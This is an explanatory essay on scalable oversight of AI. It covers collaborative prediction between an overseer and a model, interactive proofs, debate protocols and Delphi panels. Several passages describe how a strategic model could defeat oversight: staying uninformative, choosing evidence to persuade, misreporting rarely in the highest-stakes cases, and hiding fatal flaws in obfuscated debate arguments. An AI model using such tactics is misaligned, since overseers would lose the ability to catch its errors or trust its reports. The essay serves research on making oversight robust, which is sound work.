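Suppose a program fails exactly when a setting in one file differs from a setting in another. Each setting is on or off with equal probability, independently of the other. The overseer can see one setting and the model can see the other. Whatever each sees, it estimates a 50% chance of failure, so they agree immediately and further rounds add nothing. Yet they would have known the answer if each had stated its setting.

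*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this example with two random bits to explain why agreement does not guarantee that people have pooled their information. Both parties are honest and unbiased, and they are perfectly calibrated because half of these programs do fail. Yet their average squared error stays at 0.25, although their combined evidence could bring it to zero.

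The loss can be much larger when there are more possible answers. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which each party holds a random number and they must name the sum, which wraps back to zero after the largest possible number, so every answer is equally likely. A correct answer of zero earns slightly more than any other correct answer, so both parties immediately recommend zero and never change their minds. With 100 possible numbers, they are right 1% of the time, though they would always be right if they told each other their numbers.

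Agreement can also last a long time and then break down. In another game from the same paper, two parties each hold a whole number from 1 to 100. The numbers are either equal or one apart, and the parties have to say which. Any given pair of equal numbers, such as 50 and 50, is somewhat more likely than any given pair of neighbours, such as 50 and 51. Someone holding 50 still thinks "different" is more likely, because the other number could be 49 or 51. Someone holding 1 or 100 has only one possible neighbour, and so says "equal". When both say "different", each learns that the other does not hold 1 or 100. The range then runs from 2 to 99, and another round of "different" rules out those two numbers as well.

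If both parties hold 50, they wrongly agree on "different" for 49 rounds, then both switch to "equal" in the fiftieth. If they hold 50 and 51, they give the same answers in the same rounds, but this time they switch from right to wrong. An observer who stopped after twenty rounds would have seen only agreement in either case. The parties could have settled the question at the start by each saying whether their number was odd or even.

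### When opinions carry enough of the evidence

In other cases, a probability does reveal the evidence behind it. Suppose a program is dangerous only if a folder with a similar name exists and users can write to it. The overseer knows whether the folder exists, and the model knows whether users can write to it. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. A party whose condition is false reports a 0% chance of danger, and a party whose condition is true reports 50%. Each can therefore infer what the other knows, and both will know the answer after one exchange.

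Collina, Gupta and colleagues look for a general condition that separates such cases from the two settings. They consider sets of prediction rules that use the overseer's evidence, the model's, or both. Their *weak learning* condition requires that whenever a rule using both predicts better than a constant guess, a rule using only one party's evidence also does so, even if only slightly. This must hold for any mix of cases. The two settings violate the condition because comparing them gives the answer, but neither helps on its own.

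They also require more of the parties than calibration. Among the cases where the last two predictions were *p* and *q*, no rule in a party's own set may predict better than the party did. This rules out an overseer who ignores good evidence and copies the model, provided the overseer's set contains a rule that uses that evidence. If the parties meet this requirement and their rules satisfy weak learning, their final predictions are, on average over many cases, about as accurate as the best joint rule, even though neither party sees the other's evidence.

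The condition holds for rules that add up pieces of evidence with fixed weights, as in a checklist score. After enough rounds, the parties do at least as well as the best weighted sum of everything they know between them. For perfect reasoners, this is true whatever their shared prior. In the two-settings example, the best weighted sum is a constant 50%, so the guarantee ensures only that the parties do no worse than if they always answered 50%.

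*Collaborative Prediction* also gives a direct argument for more than one round. It constructs a case in which the best predictions from each party's evidence, and from both parties' evidence together, are all weighted sums, yet no way of combining the two opening predictions is as accurate as the best joint prediction. An overseer who collected one opinion from each side and combined them, by averaging or any other method, would lose information that a longer exchange could recover.

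Bedaywi and colleagues have each party report which of a few broad categories its evidence falls into, rather than its opinion. An algorithm chooses the categories in advance to be useful for the decision. If some short exchange would lead to a good decision, the algorithm finds an exchange that does so. Its length does not depend on how much evidence there might be, though it can be exponentially longer than the shortest. They show that this requires weaker assumptions about the evidence than weak learning does. But the algorithm must be given the probability of each combination of evidence and the value of every action, and the parties must want the same outcome. An overseer who knew all that about a strong model's evidence would need much less help.

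### Real overseers and strategic models

In the calibration protocol, both parties learn the right answer after each case. In scalable oversight, the overseer doesn't get this feedback. It could practise on questions with known answers and hope to stay calibrated on the others, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, especially if the other questions are harder.

A small change to the calculation above shows the effect of poor calibration. Suppose that, when the model says *p* and the overseer replies *q*, the true rate of faults is *m*. Then the average squared error falls by

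(*p* − *m*)² − (*q* − *m*)²,

so the reply is an improvement only if it is closer than the model's number to the true rate. If the model says 30%, the overseer says 60% and 40% of such programs are faulty, the squared error rises by 0.03. The overseer was right to move up from 30% but moved too far. An overseer with automation bias would tend to make the opposite mistake and stay too close to the model's number. It would then gain less than its own evidence allows, although its replies could still be slightly better than the model's.

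The argument offers some protection against a model that reports strategically. How much the error falls in each round depends only on the calibration of whoever has just spoken. If the overseer stays calibrated and has the last word, its final predictions are on average at least as accurate as the model's, whatever the model's goal. An AI overseer could run the calibration algorithm itself, because the algorithm works with any conversation partner as long as the true answers arrive afterwards.

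But this may not be worth much if the model's last predictions are bad. A strategic model can say 50% every time and reveal nothing, or make its later predictions worse than its earlier ones. The model's turns then need not reduce error, so there is no guarantee that the parties will agree within a certain number of rounds or that a longer conversation will be more accurate than a short one. A model can also choose its evidence to please or persuade the overseer without stating a false probability.

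Averages also hide rare deception. A model that misreports in one case in a thousand can raise the average squared error by at most 0.001, even if the overseer is completely wrong each time. The model might pick the cases where a mistake would do the most damage. An overseer who had checked its calibration over many routine cases would be unlikely to notice.

### Paying for reasons

Most of these protocols exchange only numbers or recommended actions, but people usually also explain their reasons. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanations are useful because experts' evidence often overlaps. Suppose an overseer starts at 50% and two experts each say 80%. The overseer should move to about 94% if their evidence is independent, but only to 80% if both rely on the same test result. The experts' numbers are the same in both cases, so the overseer needs to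 know their reasons. Reasons would also resolve Aumann's coin example, where nobody knew how many tosses a number was based on, and the example of the two settings.

Srinivasan and colleagues design a payment scheme for obtaining such reasons. Experts report one after another to a supervisor, and each can see the earlier reports. After each report, the supervisor makes a forecast. Once the outcome is known, the scheme pays each expert based on how much their report improved the supervisor's forecast, and pays the supervisor based on the forecast's accuracy. It measures accuracy by the logarithm of the probability that the supervisor gave to the actual outcome.

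For example, an expert who moves the supervisor from 50% to 80% gains 0.47 if the event happens and loses 0.92 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the chance is 80% can expect to gain 0.19 on average, while one who believes it is 50% but claims 80% can expect to lose 0.22. Unlike a model rewarded whenever the overseer approves of its answer, the expert loses by persuading the supervisor of something false.

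The payments alone would not get experts to explain their reports, because writing down reasons takes effort and a bare number would sway the supervisor just as much. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore have the supervisor commit to ignoring any report that comes without reasons. They prove that reporting honestly, with honest reasons, is then an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can expect to do better by reporting differently while everyone else keeps to the scheme.

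This answers part of the worry about strategic models, but the theorem assumes perfect reasoners, and calculating the payments still requires knowing the true outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues also discuss a version for questions whose answers are never learned. In their mathematical model, giving a reason reveals which evidence an expert's belief rests on. A weak overseer reading a strong model's explanation in ordinary language would first have to work out whether the evidence was real and supported the conclusion.

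## Exchange as verification: interactive proofs and debate

The agreement theorems need honest or calibrated parties. An *interactive proof* drops this requirement for the stronger party, which may have unlimited computing power and may lie whenever that helps. A weak *verifier* questions this *prover* about a claim, then accepts or rejects it. A prover who follows the rules can get the verifier to accept a true claim, but no prover can get it to accept a false one, except with some small probability. For some problems, every extra round halves that probability. This is about the best theoretical argument for giving a weak overseer many rounds.

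### Comparing two graphs

Suppose a colour-blind person has two socks that look identical to them, and a friend says the socks are different colours. The colour-blind person can put the socks behind their back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask the friend whether they were swapped. The friend can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they match.

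*Computational Complexity*, lecture notes from EPFL, applies the same idea to a harder problem. A *graph* is a set of points with lines between some of them, like a map of computers and cables. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six computers is not isomorphic to two separate triangles of three, even though every computer has two cables in both cases. In large graphs the difference can be very hard to find. According to *Graph Isomorphism* (Xiao, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), nobody knows how to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graphs.

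A prover who claims that two graphs are isomorphic can simply write down the renaming. Nobody knows an equally short written proof that two graphs are *not* isomorphic, but a prover can establish it in conversation:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier renames that graph's points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs it came from.
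4. The verifier compares this with the coin toss and rejects the claim if the prover was wrong.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled graph matches only one of them, and an all-powerful prover can always tell which. In the example, it would check whether the shuffled network is one ring or two triangles. If the graphs are isomorphic, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so a cheating prover, however powerful, can only guess the result of the coin toss and passes with probability 1/2.

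Each round uses a new coin toss and a new shuffle, so earlier rounds don't help the prover. A prover defending a false claim passes two rounds with probability 1/4 and twenty with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. An honest prover passes all twenty, so the extra rounds never cause a true claim to be rejected.

A false claim has a one-in-a-million chance of passing, but a claim that has passed can be more likely than that to be false. If only one claim in a thousand were true to begin with, about one in a thousand accepted claims would be false.

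### What IP = PSPACE adds

The graph protocol depends on a special feature of one problem, but interactive proofs exist for a huge range of problems. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that the classes IP and PSPACE are the same. IP is the class of problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a prover's answer by questioning it. PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves is in PSPACE, for example, so a verifier with far too little time to find the best move could still check a prover's answer.

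The proof turns a claim about an enormous calculation into claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree ten agree at no more than ten points, so if the verifier picks one of a billion points at random, the chance that a false polynomial matches the true one there is at most one in 100 million. A series of these random checks reduces the original claim to a single value that the verifier can calculate.

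This needs a precise mathematical description of the whole calculation. Nobody has a formula for whether a contract clause is fair, because that depends on somebody's judgment. Complexity theorists model such judgment as a *black box*, which answers questions without revealing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false once calculations may consult a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a simple reason. If the final result depends on all of the black box's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no single-prover method avoids this in general.

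Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) provides newer evidence that a second prover can help. It reports results that together give the first black box relative to which several provers can prove more than a single prover can. These provers are on the same side but cannot talk to each other during questioning.

### What an ordinary conversation lacks

The graph protocol works because the prover sees the shuffled graph but not the coin toss, so it doesn't know which answer would support its claim. But when a reviewer asks a model how its program keeps people out of other folders, the question makes clear that describing a working check would be reassuring.

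The verifier can also check the answer without help, by looking at the coin. But the reviewer has to judge whether an explanation is sound, which a weak overseer is bad at. Making a folder called "/safedir-private" and trying to open a file in it is much closer to looking at the coin.

The biggest difference is in how errors combine. Multiplying 1/2 by itself twenty times is valid only because a lucky guess in one round doesn't make a lucky guess in the next more likely. An overseer's misunderstandings, however, persist from round to round. A reviewer who doesn't realise that "/safedir-private" begins with "/safedir" will accept the faulty check in the first round and again in the twentieth, however the model words its explanation.

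Suppose that for 10% of false claims the overseer has a misunderstanding that makes every check seem to succeed. For the other 90%, each round independently exposes the claim with probability 1/2. The chance of accepting a false claim after *n* rounds is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ.

The chance of error is 55% after one round, about 13% after five and just over 10% after twenty. If all the errors had been independent, twenty rounds would have reduced it to one in a million. Adding overseers doesn't help either if they share the same misunderstanding.

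### Debate: narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate replaces the verifier's random questions with an opposing model that has an incentive to look for mistakes. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues propose, two models take turns making short statements up to a limit.

Their main theorem concerns *optimal play*, in which each model makes the best statement available, given that the other will do the same. With a suitable polynomial-time judge and a polynomial number of statements, optimal play gives the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. With no statements, the judge can answer only what it can work out alone. With one, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once found. With two, the first model wins only if it has a statement to which the second has no good reply. Theorists believe that each additional statement lets the judge settle more questions. According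 to Chen and colleagues, the result also holds with a black box, which is why researchers interested in human judgment turned to debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. If she gives the correct figure of 95, she is committed to 74 between 500 and 1,000, where there are only 73. Bob points to that half. Alice now has to split her 74 between the numbers below 750 and those above, and at least one of the two figures must be wrong. After about ten halvings, a single number is left, and Alice's count for it is wrong. Apart from adding and subtracting, the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

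Here each round halves the part of the argument still in dispute, rather than adding to an impression of who is right. The judge needs to be right only about what is left at the end. A model that abandons its line of argument for a new one loses.

The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made up of simple yes-or-no steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step, and the other, Bob, either accepts them all or gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's message, Alice's result for that step and the two values it was based on, which comes to log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a calculation of *s* steps, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The paper proves that the judge needs to read only a logarithmic amount for any problem that debate can decide efficiently, though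 the proof assumes all-powerful debaters.

That is a large assumption, because Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong. He can count the primes himself for numbers below 1,000, but no real model could do so for numbers with hundreds of digits.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe testing debate with human judges and debaters. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

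Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a number of more than 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, and breaks this claim into two parts:

- there is no prime factor less than some number *X*;
- there is no prime factor greater than *X*.

The honest debater knows that this is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. But the honest debater can't say which part is wrong. Anyone who could reliably do that, and do the same for each smaller range, could factor the number. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either.

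In the prime-counting debate, halving the dispute led straight to the error. Here, the honest debater has to guess which half contains the flaw at each step. If there is one flaw and the argument is split in half twenty times, the debater finds it with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A cheating prover had the same chance of fooling the verifier in the graph protocol.

The judge can't reject an argument just because a critic is sure it contains an error, since a dishonest critic can say the same of a correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one side says probably holds and the other says probably contains a mistake. Checking any one step is unlikely to distinguish the two cases, because almost every step in the flawed argument is also correct.

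Barnes and Christiano don't think that RSA-2048 itself would defeat a debate, since a judge could learn that checking a primality test is much easier than finding factors. They were more worried by physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string, because they built obfuscated arguments for every one they were studying. To build such an argument, a debater chooses a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer. The method was less clearly useful in free-form debates, partly because dishonest debaters already had easier tricks, such as ambiguity.

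They conclude that a debate can be trusted if the argument is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. The later protocols roughly follow these two approaches.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *doubly-efficient debate*, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of an argument that a person could in principle check in full. The other, Bob, names one step as wrong, and the overseer checks only that step, so the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument is. An honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation doesn't work, because an honest Bob can go through all the steps himself.

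The protocol also has a version for human judgments that vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. She has to estimate what share of people would agree the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether it exists, and Alice wins if the share who say it does is close enough to her estimate. The honest side wins with at least 60% probability, and repeating the debate can raise that.

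This version requires that if the probability of each of people's answers shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result shifts by at most *K* times as much. The number of human judgments is then proportional to *K*² and doesn't grow with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, though, settling one objection takes tens of millions of judgments even when *K* is 1.

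The larger difficulty is that a complete argument humans can check has to exist and be short enough to write down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may reach an answer by a short route no person could follow, while the version a person could check is far too long for the model to produce. For a large program, for example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

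### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate* lets Alice go back to breaking a claim into parts without writing everything out. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob only has to estimate how likely the sub-claims are to be true, instead of finding the flaw. Alice then chooses one sub-claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to his error. The debate continues with that sub-claim, and a person judges the last one.

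Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it, so he gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true but the whole argument no chance. Whichever sub-claim Alice picks will probably be true, so she can show only that Bob's estimate for it was one percentage point too low, and she gains almost nothing from the argument.

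The protocol has to prevent Bob from winning against true claims in the same way, by casting a little doubt on everything. It therefore requires Alice's argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each sub-claim has at most an *ε* chance of error, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing, for some modest number *ρ*. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the supporting studies (a sixth of all the studies) to be wrong, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 100, because an error in any one of them is enough to change the conclusion.

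An honest Alice can beat any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every sub-claim she raises. The rewards grow by a factor of *ρ* each round, so she can more than recover what she lost to Bob's earlier lies once his estimates are checked against a human's answer. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with only moderately more computing power than hers can keep her average reward low, even when her argument is unstable and obfuscated. The protocol thus errs towards rejecting true claims, since an honest Alice may lose when the only arguments for a correct answer are unstable.

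The practical drawbacks are considerable. The computing power Bob needs grows with 2³*^q*, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion, so each split must have few parts. The honest side's guaranteed reward also shrinks with every level of the debate. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096, which might be hard to detect in training. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

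### Random checks return

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Bob may object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he can show this. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

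If Alice falsely says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her conclusion, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers she cites, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false report by checking one of them at random. If she said 50 out of 99, a single false report could decide the matter, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol doesn't allow such an argument.

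With three levels of sub-claims and *ρ* = 4, one debate catches the lie with probability 1/64. Bob chooses afresh in each debate, so repetition raises the chance of catching the lie, as it does in the graph protocol, and about 300 debates catch it with a probability of 99%. If each claim had 99 parts, an exhaustive search could require checking nearly a million sub-claims.

This Bob can follow the same rule against any opponent, whereas the estimator's winning strategy in the 2025 protocol depends on what Alice does. The guarantee also holds for each question, not only on average. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgment as a black box. To handle more delicate arguments, a protocol would need some information about how people's judgments relate to one another.

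Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They show that stable problems may not need a debate. In their protocols, a single prover commits to its answers before the verifier picks a few at random to check. Suppose that a result would survive errors in 5% of the human judgments behind it. To change the result, a prover must falsify more than 5% of them, so 100 random checks have a more than 99% chance of finding a false one.

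### When the overseer is wrong

In most of these theorems, once a debate has narrowed to a single step, the person's judgment of that step is correct by definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) allow answers to vary randomly and independently, but leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about certain questions.

Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with occasional mistakes but does little about a misunderstanding that most people share. Stability has the same limit, since a conclusion that can withstand errors in a sixth of the studies can still be wrong if reviewers overlook the same flaw in half of them.

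Irving is looking for protocols that can withstand some kinds of systematic error, such as people's optimism that a new safety scheme might work. This bias matters because many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on safety research done by AI. If every debate about a new scheme ends with a question to someone who shares that optimism, rerunning the debate will mostly produce the same mistake.

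## Delphi panels: the pull of the median and the pull of the truth

The Delphi method lets several people answer the same question and compare answers without meeting, which may make one person's mistake easier to catch. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s for questions on which experts have opinions but no firm knowledge, such as when a new technology will arrive. The organisers collect everyone's answer in every round, so they can see who changed their answer and, if they know the truth, whether the change was an improvement.

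Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Each person answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously.
2. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers. This is usually the *median*, which is the middle answer, and the two *quartiles*, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
3. Everyone answers again and may keep or change their answer. The organiser can repeat the summary and the revision several times.
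4. After the last round, the organiser takes the median as the group's answer.

RAND's researchers hoped Delphi panels would avoid some well-known faults of meetings. Whoever talks most has a lot of influence, even though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of what people say serves their own interests or the group's and doesn't help solve the problem. People also give in to majorities, as the psychologist Solomon Asch showed by surrounding participants with confederates who gave obviously wrong answers. In a Delphi panel, people answer anonymously, the summary leaves out irrelevant remarks, and panellists can go on disagreeing because the organiser needs only a median.

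According to Bolger and colleagues, panels may continue until the answers hardly change any more. That rule detects convergence, and a panel could meet it even if every member were wrong.

### What a second round did

In 1968 Dalkey's team tested the Delphi method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 14 groups of 11 to 30. The questions came from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, or how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an estimate. Their estimates for the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Between rounds they saw the median and quartiles of their group's estimates.

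From the first round to the second, the median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80, so 64% of the medians that changed improved. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, a result this lopsided would have occurred less than 1% of the time. None of the 11 groups in this comparison had more medians worsen than improve. The improvements in the median were mostly small, but individual students became much more accurate because those with wild guesses moved towards the others.

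To test whether a second look at the questions was enough to produce this, Dalkey had two groups answer again without feedback. Rethinking alone clearly did not help. The median of the group that waited a day improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, while the median of the group that waited half an hour improved on four and got worse on seven. Both groups then saw the usual summary and answered a third time. The half-hour group's median improved on nine questions and got worse on five, but the one-day group's improved on six and got worse on six, so the evidence that the summary helped is not entirely consistent.

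### Why the median improves at all

It isn't obvious why a group should become more accurate by looking at its own answers, since it gets no new facts. Dalkey starts his explanation by distinguishing *holdouts*, who keep their first answer, from *swingers*, who change it. The holdouts' first answers were usually closer to the truth than the swingers'.

Suppose the true answer is 100. The holdouts' answers average 110, the swingers' average 210, and there are equally many of each, so the group's average is 160. If the swingers now move halfway towards the group's average, their own average falls to 185 and the group's falls to 147.5. The group has improved although nobody has learned anything about the subject. It improved because the people who moved were further off to begin with. (A median needs a little more than this. If everyone who moved stopped at the median or short of it, the median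 would stay where it was, so some people have to cross it.)

Drift towards the group can't be the whole explanation. If the swingers only drifted towards the group, holdouts who started out more accurate than the whole group would stay more accurate. But the whole group beat its holdouts in 94 cases in the first round and 125 in the second, so in some of those cases the swingers must have brought in something the holdouts lacked.

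Dalkey therefore describes two forces acting on each person. The "pull of the median" is much stronger. The further someone's answer was from the median, the more likely they were to change it and the larger the change. The pull of the true answer is also visible, because among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more. Dalkey couldn't explain how this worked, beyond saying that the students seemed to have some information their first answers hadn't used.

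The students' ratings of their own confidence or competence offer little support for the idea that people with a poor basis for their answer know it and so give way more easily. The students who rated themselves highest on a question were never more accurate than the whole group, though Dalkey had expected them to be. Errors were smaller on questions where the group's average rating was high, so the students were much better at judging which questions were hard than which of them was right.

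In an exchange between one overseer and one model, the model's answer takes the place of the median. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, but a model's answer has no such guarantee. If overseers behave like these students, how far they move will depend mostly on their distance from the model's answer and only a little on their distance from the truth.

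### Spread shrinks faster than error

Before any feedback, the spread of a group's answers was a good guide to its error. On average, questions with twice the spread had about twice the error. This seems to imply that a group whose answers have moved closer together has also moved closer to the truth, which people had used as an argument for Delphi.

Dalkey found that for a given spread of answers, the error was larger in the second round than in the first, because the answers had bunched together faster than they had improved. Dalkey concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". An organiser should therefore trust a narrow range of answers less after feedback than before it.

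When a group's first median was very close to the truth, later changes moved it away on average, for the same reason that an overseer who starts at 95% accuracy has more to lose than to gain from revising. Dalkey suggested that skipping the second round might be better on such questions, if they could be identified in advance. Another suggestion was to weaken the feedback by telling each person only where they stood in the group, for example higher than 80% of the others. This would still give them a reason to reconsider, but no number to move to.

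Later rounds may also add less than the second. In a four-round experiment by Dalkey, answers were most accurate in round two and got worse after that. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*, which compared four techniques in real sales forecasting by ongoing work groups, likewise lists Delphi's first round among the greatest improvements.

### Whether reasons help

People can learn from a median that others disagree with them, but not whether the others know more. Written reasons ought to fix this. Delphi organisers commonly ask the people with the highest and lowest answers to explain themselves, then share the explanations with everyone.

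Giving participants reasons for others' answers did not improve accuracy in Dalkey's tests. In the four-round experiment, answers started to get worse in the round when participants received the reasons, but there was no comparison group, so the reasons may not have been the cause. A second experiment gave reasons to one group and withheld them from another. The group that received them was no more accurate and improved no more between rounds. Both tests were small, with twenty questions each, and the reasons came from students who were also guessing. Dalkey thought that "piling opinion on opinion" might soon stop helping, while hard information would continue to help, but no experiment in the series fed back hard information.

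Later research is more favourable to Delphi as a whole. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed studies that compared Delphi with other group methods. Delphi did better than a simple statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. They also warn that it is hard to generalise about Delphi from these experiments, because the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from RAND's original method.

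The 2023 experiment by Bolger and colleagues, who include Wright and Rowe, sets out the case for giving reasons. Reasons should encourage changes for the better, which the paper calls *virtuous opinion change*, because readers can compare the arguments without having to rely on how many people hold each view. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that changing one's opinion after deliberation is most likely to be appropriate when the group's members are varied and the minority view has some protection.

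Written reasons had little effect in the 2023 experiment. Participants saw between 6 and 18 answers, each with a written reason, and two thirds of the answers went against their own forecast. Some participants saw the same argument behind every answer on a given side, and others saw three different ones. Neither the number of answers nor the variety of arguments detectably affected accuracy. Participants changed no more than about one answer in ten in any condition. Those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but their accuracy didn't improve more than other participants'.

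On one of the ten questions, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better, so the arguments there were persuasive but misleading. Bolger and colleagues point out that forecasts may be a hard case, since an event can fail to happen despite excellent reasons to expect it. Reasons may help more when they bear directly on the answer, as a failing test bears on whether a program works. The participants were also less willing to change their answers than members of real Delphi panels, who tend to revise theirs a good deal between rounds. Yes-or-no questions don't allow partial revisions.

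### Difficult questions and tricky ones

A panel's starting point also matters in a way that averages over many questions can hide. Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, asked 52 students five questions, ten times each. Every question had one right answer, one wrong answer and the option "I am not sure". After each round, the students saw how many of the people connected to them had chosen each option. They did not discuss their answers.

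The payments encouraged people to admit when they were unsure. A right answer earned 10 tokens, a wrong answer earned nothing, and "I am not sure" earned 6, so giving an answer earned more on average only if the person was more than 60% likely to be right by their own estimate. This let the experimenters separate two properties that a yes-or-no format can't distinguish. A question's *difficulty* is the share of people who don't get it right at first, whether they are wrong or unsure. Its *trickiness* is the share who confidently give the wrong answer.

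| Question | Right at first | Wrong at first | Unsure at first | Right after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cards to turn over | 25% | 46% | 29% | 27% |
| More white dots or more black | 25% | 16% | 59% | 82% |
| How long 100 machines take | 41% | 35% | 24% | 60% |
| Whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon | 41% | 27% | 32% | 59% |
| The name of a film character | 37% | 8% | 55% | 78% |

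The card and dot questions were equally difficult, with initial accuracy of 25% on each, but their final accuracy differed by 55 percentage points. In the card puzzle, four cards show 3, 8, red and brown, and you must say which to turn over to test whether every card with an even number on one side is red on the other. Many people choose the 8 and the red card. The correct choice is the 8 and the brown card, because an even number on the back of the brown card would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the red card could. The dot picture was nearly impossible to judge by eye, but everyone knew that the experimenters had given one person the answer, and people who had no idea said so and waited for a signal.

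Across all five questions, people who were right in the first round stayed right about 90% of the time. About 50% of those who began unsure were right by the end, compared with only about 25% of those who began wrong. Most of the learning therefore came from people who at first said they didn't know.

Girard and colleagues suggest a simple rule for this: people who start out right or wrong stay that way, and the unsure eventually join whichever group is larger. Applied to the figures in the table, the rule predicts that 25% will end up right on the cards and 84% on the dots, very close to what happened. It overestimates the share who end up right on the other three questions, predicting 65%, 73% and 92%. The rule treats questions of logic and questions of fact alike, and in the experiment the type of question made no difference either. That is rather discouraging, because anyone could have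 worked out the card puzzle without looking at the other answers.

The experiment had only five questions and four sessions, and no comparison group answered ten times without feedback. The answer format may also have made the results worse. In an earlier experiment by Rahwan and colleagues, people typed an exact number for the machine question, and most of the connected groups reached the right answer even though a wrong one was several times more common at first. An exact number is easier to check than a range, and an answer is easier to check when it comes with an argument, which these students couldn't give.

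The path check in the faulty file function from earlier looks right, so many reviewers would approve it without feeling unsure. If they behaved like these students, they would be the hardest to correct, and reviewers with doubts would tend to join them. An experiment can let overseers answer "I am not sure" before the exchange starts. Forcing a yes or a no groups the unsure overseers, who are most able to learn, with the confidently wrong ones.

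### Panels made of language models

Delphi studies with human experts are slow and expensive. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which replaced the experts with language models. Each panel had five simulated experts, such as a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst, all played by the same model with different instructions. Another model acted as the organiser and summarised their estimates and arguments.

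The panels did well when Lorenz and Fritz asked them to predict how often various AI agents succeed at security tasks. Two leading models' estimates were off by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the average of the other agents. But these panels answered only once, without any exchange, so the result shows what the models knew, not what a second round adds. Lorenz and Fritz compared the two-round panels with human experts on questions that have no known answer.

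*The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) has the same gap. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published sources of expert consensus, mostly on medical topics. This measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Speed and Metwally then ran new panels of people and AI, but these had only one round.

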